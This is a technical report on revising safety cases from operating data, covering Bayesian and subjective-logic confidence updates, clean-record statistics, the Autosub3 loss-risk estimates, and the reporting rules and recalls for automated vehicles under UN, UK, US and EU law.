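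| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The two robots can inspect the pump hall without hitting people or equipment. | No change |
| Context | One lit hall with a level floor, and one supervisor for both robots. | As before, but someone has walked the route within the past hour, and only one robot moves at a time. |
| Sub-claim about stopping | Each robot stops short of any obstacle that its sensors register. | Each robot stops short of at least 990 in 1,000 obstacles that are 5 cm thick or more and that its sensors register. |
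| Sub-claim about thin objects | None | After the walk, a robot meets an object thinner than 5 cm in at most 1 mission in 100. |
| Sub-claim about takeover | When a robot does not stop for an obstacle, the supervisor takes over in time. | No change, and still no trials |
| Assumption | An obstacle that the sensors cannot register lies on a route in at most 1 mission in 100. | No change |
| Evidence | Stopping trials with boxes, posts and dummies. | The same trials, repeated with software 4.3, and the cable trials. |

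The new sub-claim about thin objects has no evidence yet, because the engineers can only learn how well the walks work from future missions, so they tag it as deferred. If the sub-claim is true, about 8 in every 10,000 missions will require the supervisor to catch a thin object that the filter missed. The figure could be as high as 19, because 50 passes are too few for a precise estimate.

The change log records how the engineers got from one version to the other:

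| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 7. Repaired in part, with two sub-claims still open |
| Finding | At 10:42:11.00, robot 1 (software 4.2) discarded 6 laser points from a cable 2.5 m ahead. Log hash attached. |
| Defeater | The robots do not stop for some thin obstacles that their scanners register. |
| Elements affected | The stopping sub-claim, the step from the trials to that sub-claim, the takeover sub-claim and the top claim |
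| Element judged unaffected | The assumption about obstacles that the sensors cannot register, because the scanner registered the cable |
| Interim measure | The hall manager stopped both robots that day. They resumed the next day, one at a time, after a route walk. |
| Response | New filter, narrower stopping claim and a walk before every launch |
| New evidence | 46 detections in 50 passes with a cable, and a repeat of the original trials |
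| Disagreement | The technician wanted to keep both robots stopped until the takeover trials. |
| Residual doubt | If the walk and the filter both miss a thin object, only the supervisor can prevent a collision. |
| Approval | The lead safety engineer, who did not work on the filter, approved the argument. The hall manager approved the walks. |
| Review again | After the takeover trials, after any change to the filter, or if a robot meets a thin object after a walk |

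## How far should operating data change confidence in a claim?

The revised safety case for the pump hall claims that after a route walk, a robot meets a thin object in at most 1 mission in 100. This claim has no evidence yet. Each future mission will add a little evidence for or against it, and the engineers need a rule for how much that should change their confidence in the claim.

Bayes' rule is the standard one. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution that shows how plausible they find each possible value before the new data arrive. They then give more weight to the values that predict the new data well, which produces the posterior. For a safeguard that either works or fails, the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution. Beta(s, f) stands for s earlier successes and f earlier failures, and its mean is s / (s + f). After y more successes and x more failures,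 the posterior is:

Beta(s + y, f + x)

The rule treats each occasion as independent of the others, with the same chance of success every time.

### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai apply this rule to their self-taxiing aircraft. The safeguard that disengages the neural network worked in 24 of the 32 assumed flight tests, so its prior is Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75. Operators then start to disengage the network later than before, and the safeguard fails 4 times in 10 taxi operations. The posterior is Beta(30, 12), and the mean falls to 0.714.

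Four failures in 10 operations exceed the limit of two that Denney and Pai set for this safeguard, but the estimated success rate falls by less than four percentage points because the 32 tests count for more than the 10 operations. The range with a 95% probability of containing the success rate also changes little, from about 58–88% before the update to about 57–84% afterwards.

What matters most is the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. One way this can happen starts with centreline markings that the camera can't see. If the safeguard then fails to disengage the network, the aircraft may stray from the centreline, and if emergency braking fails too, it leaves the runway. Denney and Pai assume a prior of Beta(10, 190) for obscured markings, a mean of 0.05. Since the safeguard failed four times when it was needed, they reason that the markings must have been obscured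 four times, and update to Beta(14, 196). They put both new means into their risk model:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard works | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Chance that markings are obscured | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Runway departures per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 |
| Risk category | Low | Low |

The category stays the same because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. Denney and Pai therefore also calculate a risk ratio, the current estimate divided by the approved baseline. Here the ratio is 2.39 / 1.60, or 1.49, so the estimated risk has risen by about half.

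### Practical drift

Denney and Pai want to use the ratio to detect practical drift, the gradual loosening of safety margins without anyone trying to defeat the safety measures. They compare it to driving at the speed of surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit.

In Denney and Pai's example, operators next let the aircraft stray further before emergency braking starts. The estimate rises to about 24 departures per 100,000 operations, which is 15 times the baseline and above the acceptable level. At that rate, an airport would still have about 4,000 uneventful operations for every departure, so waiting for an accident is a poor way to find the problem. They suggest fitting a line through successive risk ratios and treating a rising slope as a warning.

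A risk ratio measures only the change from the baseline, and the baseline may be too high. Elsewhere in the same paper, Denney and Pai derive a limit of 1 departure per 100,000 operations for these conditions, and their baseline of 1.60 exceeds it. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real team that watched only the ratio could also miss that its baseline was over the limit.

The ratio doesn't identify the cause of a change either. Denney and Pai's published figures fit a simple formula:

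chance of departure ≈ 0.000001 + 0.0012 × (chance of obscured markings) × (chance that the safeguard fails)

The ratio would be 1.13 if only the safeguard had changed and 1.31 if only the markings had changed. Most of the increase therefore comes from changes in the runway and the weather, which Denney and Pai call operating environment drift and distinguish from practical drift. Restoring the old disengagement rule would remove the smaller part of the increase.

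### How many times was the safeguard needed?

The two updates also contradict each other. In this chain of events, the aircraft needs the safeguard only when the markings are obscured. The update for the safeguard assumes ten such occasions, with six successes and four failures, but the update for the markings assumes four. Either number could be right, but not both at once:

| | As published | Four demands | Ten demands |
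|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Beta(30, 12), mean 0.714 | Beta(24, 12), mean 0.667 | Beta(30, 12), mean 0.714 |
| Obscured markings | Beta(14, 196), mean 0.067 | Beta(14, 196), mean 0.067 | Beta(20, 190), mean 0.095 |
| Departures per 100,000, by the formula above | 2.39 | 2.77 | 3.37 |
| Risk ratio | 1.49 | 1.73 | 2.10 |

The published version combines the more favourable number from each column, so both consistent versions give a higher risk.

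The number of demands matters even more for what the engineers should do next. A safeguard that works 75% of the time would fail at least 4 times in 10 demands about 22% of the time, so that result is unremarkable. It would fail 4 times in 4 demands only once in 256, so engineers who see that result should suspect that the safeguard no longer works. They can tell the two cases apart only if the log counts demands as well as failures.

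After four failures in four demands, the updated estimate is still 0.667 because the 32 flight tests count in full. But those tests took place under the old disengagement rule, so they measured a safeguard that operators no longer use. If the engineers set them aside and start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally plausible, the same four failures give a mean of 0.17. Deciding whether old evidence still applies can therefore affect the estimate far more than the updating does.

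Denney and Pai also acknowledge that their tool carries only the means through the risk model, not the uncertainty around them, and they say engineers need to recheck the binomial model's assumptions as data accumulate.

### Penalising violations more sharply

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* departs from Bayes' rule on purpose. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

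belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2.

In tests, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then added uncertainty by hand because they couldn't be sure how good the test data were. As the simulated car drives, each window of ten video frames produces another opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief. If one of the ten has a violation, the belief is 0.75 and the disbelief is 0.083.

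The update has two steps:

new opinion = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window. ⊕ is cumulative fusion, which adds the window's evidence to the claim's, much as the beta update does. ⊠ is the refuting challenger, an operation from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). It moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. ¬ swaps belief and disbelief in the window's opinion, so the more the window counts against the claim, the more belief moves to disbelief.

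The researchers argue that a violation calls for a prompt response, while a clean window is only weak evidence that all is well. With ordinary counting, adding a ten-frame window with one bad frame to the 2,440 test results would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.62% to 95.60%. If the challenger instead moves a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, belief in the claim drops from 0.956 to 0.876, which an operator would notice.

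In the simulation, the car missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. The researchers also compared three drives:

- With repeated violations, uncertainty shrank and belief ended lower than it began.
- Without violations, uncertainty shrank and belief grew.
- On a short night drive, some uncertainty remained because there was little evidence.

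These results show that the rule behaves as its designers intended. The researchers didn't compare the scores with later failures, so the results don't show whether 0.876 is a better estimate of anything than 95.60%.

Belief recovers slowly from the sharp penalty. On the same assumption about the challenger, and without the added uncertainty, it would need about 4,400 clean frames to recover from that one bad frame. The problem gets worse over a long period because each clean window raises belief less as evidence accumulates, while each penalty still removes the same share of belief. Any steady rate of violations, even an acceptable one, would eventually drive belief towards zero unless the engineers discounted old evidence. The researchers propose such discounting for indicators that go a long time without fresh data.

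The method also treats the windows as independent, although a cone hidden behind another can stay hidden for many frames in a row. The researchers leave that problem for later work.

The score is therefore best used to decide when someone should look at the detector. Engineers can use ordinary counts to estimate how often the detector fails. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) make a related distinction in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They calculate the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, which the aircraft could act on during a mission. They think an argument written to convince people should change between missions, at well-defined points.

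### What a clean record proves

Most missions end without any harm, so engineers often have a long run of zeros to interpret. If the chance of harm in each mission is p, the chance of n missions without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p:

p ≈ 3 / n

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above this limit, a run of n clean missions would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

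Supporting the claim about thin objects takes 299 consecutive missions without a failure. Supporting the pump hall's target of at most 2 collisions per 1,000 missions takes about 1,500 missions without a collision (3 divided by 0.002), or about four years at one mission a day. A single collision raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the total to almost 2,400 missions.

For the takeover claim, n is the number of times the supervisor needed to take over. After 20 successful takeovers and no failures, the supervisor could still fail as often as 14% of the time.

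For rarer harms, the amount of operation needed becomes impractical. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatal event, according to a RAND calculation used for comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

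### Adding only the prior knowledge you can defend

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes into service, and a Bayesian prior lets them include that knowledge in an estimate. But when no events have been recorded, the choice of prior can determine the estimate. After 300 missions without a thin object, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives an average rate of 0.33%, while Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.17%. Statisticians use both as neutral starting points, and nothing about the pump hall favours either.

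Conservative Bayesian inference does not require engineers to choose a full prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with the method. The engineers state only what they can justify, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate meets our design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the data arrive.

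Zhao and colleagues prove what this worst prior looks like. Let ε be the design goal, θ the initial confidence that the system meets it, and p the looser limit that the engineers want to claim. With no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. A system that meets the goal is then as bad as the goal allows, and a system that misses it is only slightly worse than the claim, which makes it hard to detect. The number of clean missions needed for 95% confidence is about:

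n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The table applies the method to cars with a goal 100 times better than human drivers, and to the pump hall with a goal of 0.2 collisions per 1,000 missions, which is ten times stricter than the target.

| Starting point | Miles without a fatal event | Missions without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge, using 3 / n | 275 million | 1,500 |
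| 90% sure that the system meets the goal | 69 million | 415 |
| 10% sure that the system meets the goal | 476 million | 2,850 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the road testing to a quarter, but engineers need evidence to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems, together with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. The pump-hall engineers would struggle to justify 90%, because they have just discovered that their noise filter discards cables and they have never tested takeovers. The method also won't support any claim stricter than the design goal, however many clean missions follow.

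Once one fatal event is on record, a Beta(1, 1) prior requires 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 such events per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. Under its worst prior, a good car would be almost perfect, with one fatal event per million billion miles. Such a car would hardly ever have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car isn't good. The requirement depends heavily on this minimum rate, which nobody can measure. If the engineers could justify a minimum 1,000 times higher, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

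Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for a limit on the failure rate gives overly optimistic results for the expected failure rate, and vice versa. A cautious assessment therefore needs a separate worst case for each question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for the chance that software will run without failure for some future period.

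Missing detail in the log can also make a cautious assessment too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If it never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish these failure types supports the same conclusions as one that does. After one failure, the conclusions differ greatly. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before failing. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed.

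An assessor who doesn't know the type of each failure faces an easier test than one who does, although less information shouldn't make the test easier. This happens because a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, and nearly all its rare failures might be needless interventions. A missed danger would then be strong evidence against the monitor, but a failure of unknown type would be weaker evidence because it could be a needless intervention. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest resulting confidence. In the pump hall, it would be simpler to label each failure as a false stop or a missed obstacle when it happens.

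### Estimating the risk of losing Autosub3

Operators of a single expensive vehicle can't wait for millions of missions, and losing it would end data collection. In 2009, Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sent Autosub3, a 6.7-metre underwater vehicle, beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how Autosub3's operators used faults instead of losses to estimate the risk.

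Records of earlier missions, all in open water, listed 67 faults over about 2,200 km. For most of these faults, eight outside experts estimated how likely the fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. If a line jams the propeller in open water, a ship can pick up the vehicle, but the experts put the chance of loss from the same fault under an ice shelf at more than 80%.

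The operators combined the answers with the distance at which each fault had occurred, using an extended form of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival over time. The chance of surviving to distance r is a product over all the faults up to that distance:

S(r) = product of (1 − P(loss given the fault) / n)

In the standard method, n is the number of missions that got at least as far as the point where the fault occurred. For example, if 20 missions reached 5 km and one then had a fault with a 60% chance of causing a loss, the method multiplies the estimated survival by 1 − 0.6/20, or 0.97.

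For the least demanding set of missions, the centre's director would accept at most a 10% chance of losing the vehicle. The estimated chance was 26% based on the more optimistic experts' judgments and 56% based on the more pessimistic experts' judgments. For the most demanding set, the limit was 23% and the corresponding estimates were 64% and 96%.

The operators could also use the fault history to reduce the risk. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival under ice fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 km but only about 0.02 over the next 70 km. The operators could therefore run the vehicle first in open water, where they could recover it, and send it under the ice only if nothing broke. They calculated that 28 to 48 km of monitored running, depending on the set of missions, would bring the risk within the director's limits.

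That calculation relied on two favourable assumptions. The operators removed the faults of one earlier mission from the data because they had redesigned the part responsible, and they assumed ten short missions without a fault. Removing repaired faults is reasonable only if the repair works and adds no new faults. The same fault list shows that new designs can fail. On mission 415, a new design of rudder actuator overheated on its first use, and the vehicle spent most of the mission going round in circles.

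On its fourth mission under the glacier, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 km in but found its way back to open water. It had also discovered a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Four trips under this ice without a loss were too few to rule out a 50% chance of loss per trip. The operators could learn more from the vehicle's fault history. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had had a 58% chance of causing a loss. With that estimate added to the fault history, the model put the risk of loss at about 5% per mission and 9% across the two. The director approved both missions, and the vehicle returned safely each time.

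The published 9% risk of losing the vehicle over the two missions may be too low. Each mission included about 100 km under the ice after 48 km of monitored running, but the 9% fits a calculation from 48 km to 100 km, which covers only 52 km of ice. Extending the same survival curve to 148 km gives a risk of about 8% per mission and 15% for both. Two safe returns can't show which figure was right, because even with a combined risk of 30%, the vehicle would survive both missions about 70% of the time.

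Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) report that critics had objected that the statistics for the earlier Autosub2 covered only one vehicle, and that the use of expert judgement was also contentious. They replied that a thorough analysis of a single vehicle's life still has merit. The experts' estimates for Autosub3 differed widely. Averaged over 63 faults, one expert put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 7% and another at 39%. Keeping separate optimistic and pessimistic models, as the operators did before the expedition, at least lets the decision-maker see that gap.

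### When the evidence no longer fits

All these methods assume that the machine in the record is the one that will run tomorrow. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings. Starting again from zero after every update would waste useful evidence, though, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an assessor can carry over. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal event, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. The mileage that version B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

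| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles without a fatal event |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than version A needed in the first place, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met a demanding design goal but is only 80% sure that B is no worse than A. If there is good evidence that B itself meets the goal, the assessor can use that instead.

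The same method works for the pump hall's new filter. If software 4.2 had completed 415 missions without a collision, engineers who were 99% sure that 4.3 was no worse would need about 120 more missions, and engineers who were 80% sure would need about 1,100 more. A filter that keeps more laser points could make the robots stop suddenly for dust, so engineers would need support from the repeated stopping trials to justify being 99% sure.

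Companies sometimes cite a falling rate of disengagements as evidence that each version is safer than the last. Zhao and colleagues accept using such trends to plan road tests but not to support safety claims. A series of versions can improve overall even though some updates make the car worse, and the update that matters is the latest one, which has the least data. A forecast based on the trend would not reveal a bad update before the next failure.

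Past missions can also be unrepresentative when the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a car that moves to a new city as for a new software version. Even at one site, a total can hide how few missions took place in a rare condition. If the pump hall's floor is wet on 1 mission in 20, then 1,500 missions without a collision include only 75 wet ones, and the collision rate on a wet floor could still be 4%. Past missions can also be harder than ordinary ones. Most of Autosub3's earlier campaigns were trials that pushed the vehicle hard to expose its weaknesses, so its faults per kilometre may be higher than on an ordinary mission.

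Repeated data can look like more evidence than they are. If a robot passes the same 20 pumps on each of 50 missions, its log records 1,000 encounters with obstacles. For estimating how many kinds of obstacle the robot would miss, the sample size is closer to 20. Even if it detected every pump, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when missions are dependent, a system with no failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one with a few. Salako and Muhammad's later calculations help explain why. If an assessor has any doubt that the outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as a clean record grows and then falls, because a very long run without failures could mean that conditions have stayed easy. A few failures would at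 least show that the system had faced something difficult. The pump-hall engineers can reduce this doubt by recording how conditions vary and by occasionally placing test obstacles along the route.

Because supervisor takeovers can hide the robot's failures, 1,500 missions without a collision support only a claim about the robot and its supervisor together. That evidence may weaken even if the supervisor's task stays the same. Zhao and colleagues warn that people are likely to trust the software more and notice less as it improves, so the record from a supervisor's first year may not apply to the second year.

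## What do laws and standards require to be kept and reported?

The pump-hall crew can choose which takeovers to count and how long to keep its laser scans. A company that runs automated cars on public roads also has legal duties, and a crash triggers most of them.

The standards that engineers cite in safety cases are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them compulsory. They include UL 4600, with its safety performance indicators, and the international standards that Chen and colleagues list for automated cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronics that fail. ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes when nothing has failed, such as when a filter discards a cable. ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including how to monitor them in use.

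### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways until they signal the driver to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Manufacturers seeking approval under the regulation must fit a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

This recorder is more like a logbook than the pump-hall robots' logs are. It makes a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, when the driver overrides it, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The regulation does not require camera pictures or other sensor data. Investigators could therefore use the recorder to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why a car failed to detect something. Later amendments dealt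 with speeds above 60 km/h and lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafters also worked on extra recorder entries for lane changes.

Regulation 157 separately requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents, report critical ones to the approval authority and have a process for updating vehicles. It doesn't require anyone to read the recorder after an uneventful trip.

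### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a parallel Global Technical Regulation passed in the same round of meetings. It is for countries with other regulatory systems, such as the United States, and has no force in a country until that country writes it into law.

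The regulation isn't in force yet. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would take effect in about a month. In the meantime, the EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has applied since September 2024 to systems that a driver must supervise, and includes a section on monitoring how they operate.

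The new regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that it relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. The parallel text has the same structure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case has to show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task, and monitoring continues after deployment to promote safety over the vehicle's life. Of all the road rules here, these come closest to requiring manufacturers to check their safety case against what happens in service.

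The drafters already have a list of things to improve, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, which includes the recorder, in-service reporting and the safety case requirements. The original texts also left out remote assistance, where a person helps a car from a distance when it is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. This is a large gap for supervised machines because the remote assistant's screen, workload and advice can all contribute to a crash.

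The UN forum endorsed guidance on recorders only in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) shows that the drafting group was still adding recorder provisions in 2026. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes British-backed work on a data specification that would serve both performance monitoring and incident investigation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed further changes in October 2026, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

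### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants the government to authorise its vehicle as self-driving must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government can require the company to collect and share information, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its conclusions every year.

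The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including which data companies must keep and for how long. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, looks for defects afterwards. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires crash reports for this purpose, but only from the companies it names. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The companies' duties depend on the type of automation. An automated driving system is designed to do all the driving, even if a prototype still has an operator in the driver's seat. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises it continuously.

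| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

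A crash counts if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A rule limited to the moment of impact would have excluded the Tempe crash, because Uber's software disengaged 0.02 seconds earlier. Companies must also report allegations before checking them, and update their five-day reports when important new information arrives. For example, a car operated by Avride, which develops automated driving software, scraped the open door of a parked pickup truck in Dallas in December 2025, and nobody at the scene reported an injury. Avride amended its report after the other party's insurer notified it on 16 January of an injury, according to a copy of the report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

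Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order, companies mistakenly classified some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. The classification can now determine whether a company has to report a crash at all.

The order does not set how long logs must be kept or require safety cases to be revised. It also covers only crashes. Even if the robot had been a car and the cable had hung across a public road, the order would not have required a report of the supervisor's takeover, because nothing touched the cable.

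Commenters proposed several additions to NHTSA's incident reporting order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, total mileage or independent verification, and it ruled out cryptographic audit ledgers as beyond the scope of incident reporting. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

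NHTSA's main reason was the burden on companies, which it expects to file 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each. This objection is reasonable for near misses, because hardly any of Waymo's disengagements led to contact in simulation, and requiring companies to report every takeover would make the few that matter hard to find. The objection is weaker for mileage. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report automated-driving crashes spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, the total burden would rise by about 8%. NHTSA also argues that requiring mileage would change the order's purpose, and that it can ask for the figure during an investigation.

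### What researchers can do with the reports

Calculating a crash rate from these reports takes a lot of work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to compare driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies had often filed several versions of one report, and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash. Earlier versions of the order also required reports of very minor contact, such as a car scraping its underside when entering a car park.

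| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the database | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes that involved Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

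The fourth row required judgement because the raw crash counts aren't comparable. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, while companies risk penalties if they leave one out. A damage threshold alone wouldn't solve this, because a light bump can destroy an expensive sensor. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every crash and asked whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

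Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, and their rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The coding was subjective, but small errors in it wouldn't reverse the overall result, because Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes, rather than 64, to match the human rate.

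The result has other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study and that they often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. The result also doesn't apply to supervised driving. Waymo publishes no mileage for cars with an operator on board, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the other 25 Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both crashes and mileage, but NHTSA had declined to create a similar system two months earlier. Changes to the order in 2025 brought its damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, so later data should need less cleaning, but the changes did not address the missing mileage.

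### From crash reports to a recall

NHTSA's order works better for its stated purpose of finding defects. On 6 May 2026, the agency opened an investigation into Avride, which had been carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December. Crash reports filed under the order prompted the investigation, according to its opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). The document lists 16 crashes, all with an operator in the driver's seat, and one alleged minor injury. NHTSA watched a video of each crash and saw cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects.

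Avride described what followed in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January to 26 March | Avride releases three software updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways movements |
| 27 April | Avride finishes installing them on the affected vehicles |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 26 June | NHTSA requests details of the incidents and of similar behaviour |
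| 7 August | Avride replies, after reviewing the incidents together with disengagement data and near-miss records |
| 13 August | Avride's safety team identifies the fault, and its safety board decides to report it |
| 19 August | Avride files a recall covering 223 vehicles |

The crash reports led to a review of all the incidents together and to a public account of the fault, but not to the main repair, which Avride had finished before the investigation began. The review drew on records of disengagements and near misses, which companies don't have to report under the order. A regulator can therefore use crash reports to decide which companies to question, but a company needs fuller records to answer.

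Avride concluded that its software could make a wrong sideways movement with high confidence and little warning, leaving the operator too little time to prevent a collision. A safety case that relied on the operator to take over would therefore have been wrong for these movements. In August, Avride was still installing a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

The official documents do not fully match. Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA's opening document lists 16 crashes. The filing describes the recalled software as any version before the July update, but the recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), describes it as any version before the first January update. Checking whether the repair worked requires sorting the crashes by software version, and the two descriptions would put some crashes in different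 groups. The recall covers only sideways movements, not the failures to slow down or avoid objects ahead. Avride must now send NHTSA eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies across many industries, but it leaves cars, aircraft and ships' equipment largely to separate laws. Its main record-keeping duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as safety components in water or electricity supply. A robot that only inspects pumps might fall outside that class.

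Under the Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Its provider, usually the developer, and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and use that data when it reassesses the risks. This duty is similar to rechecking a safety case, though the Act doesn't use that term.

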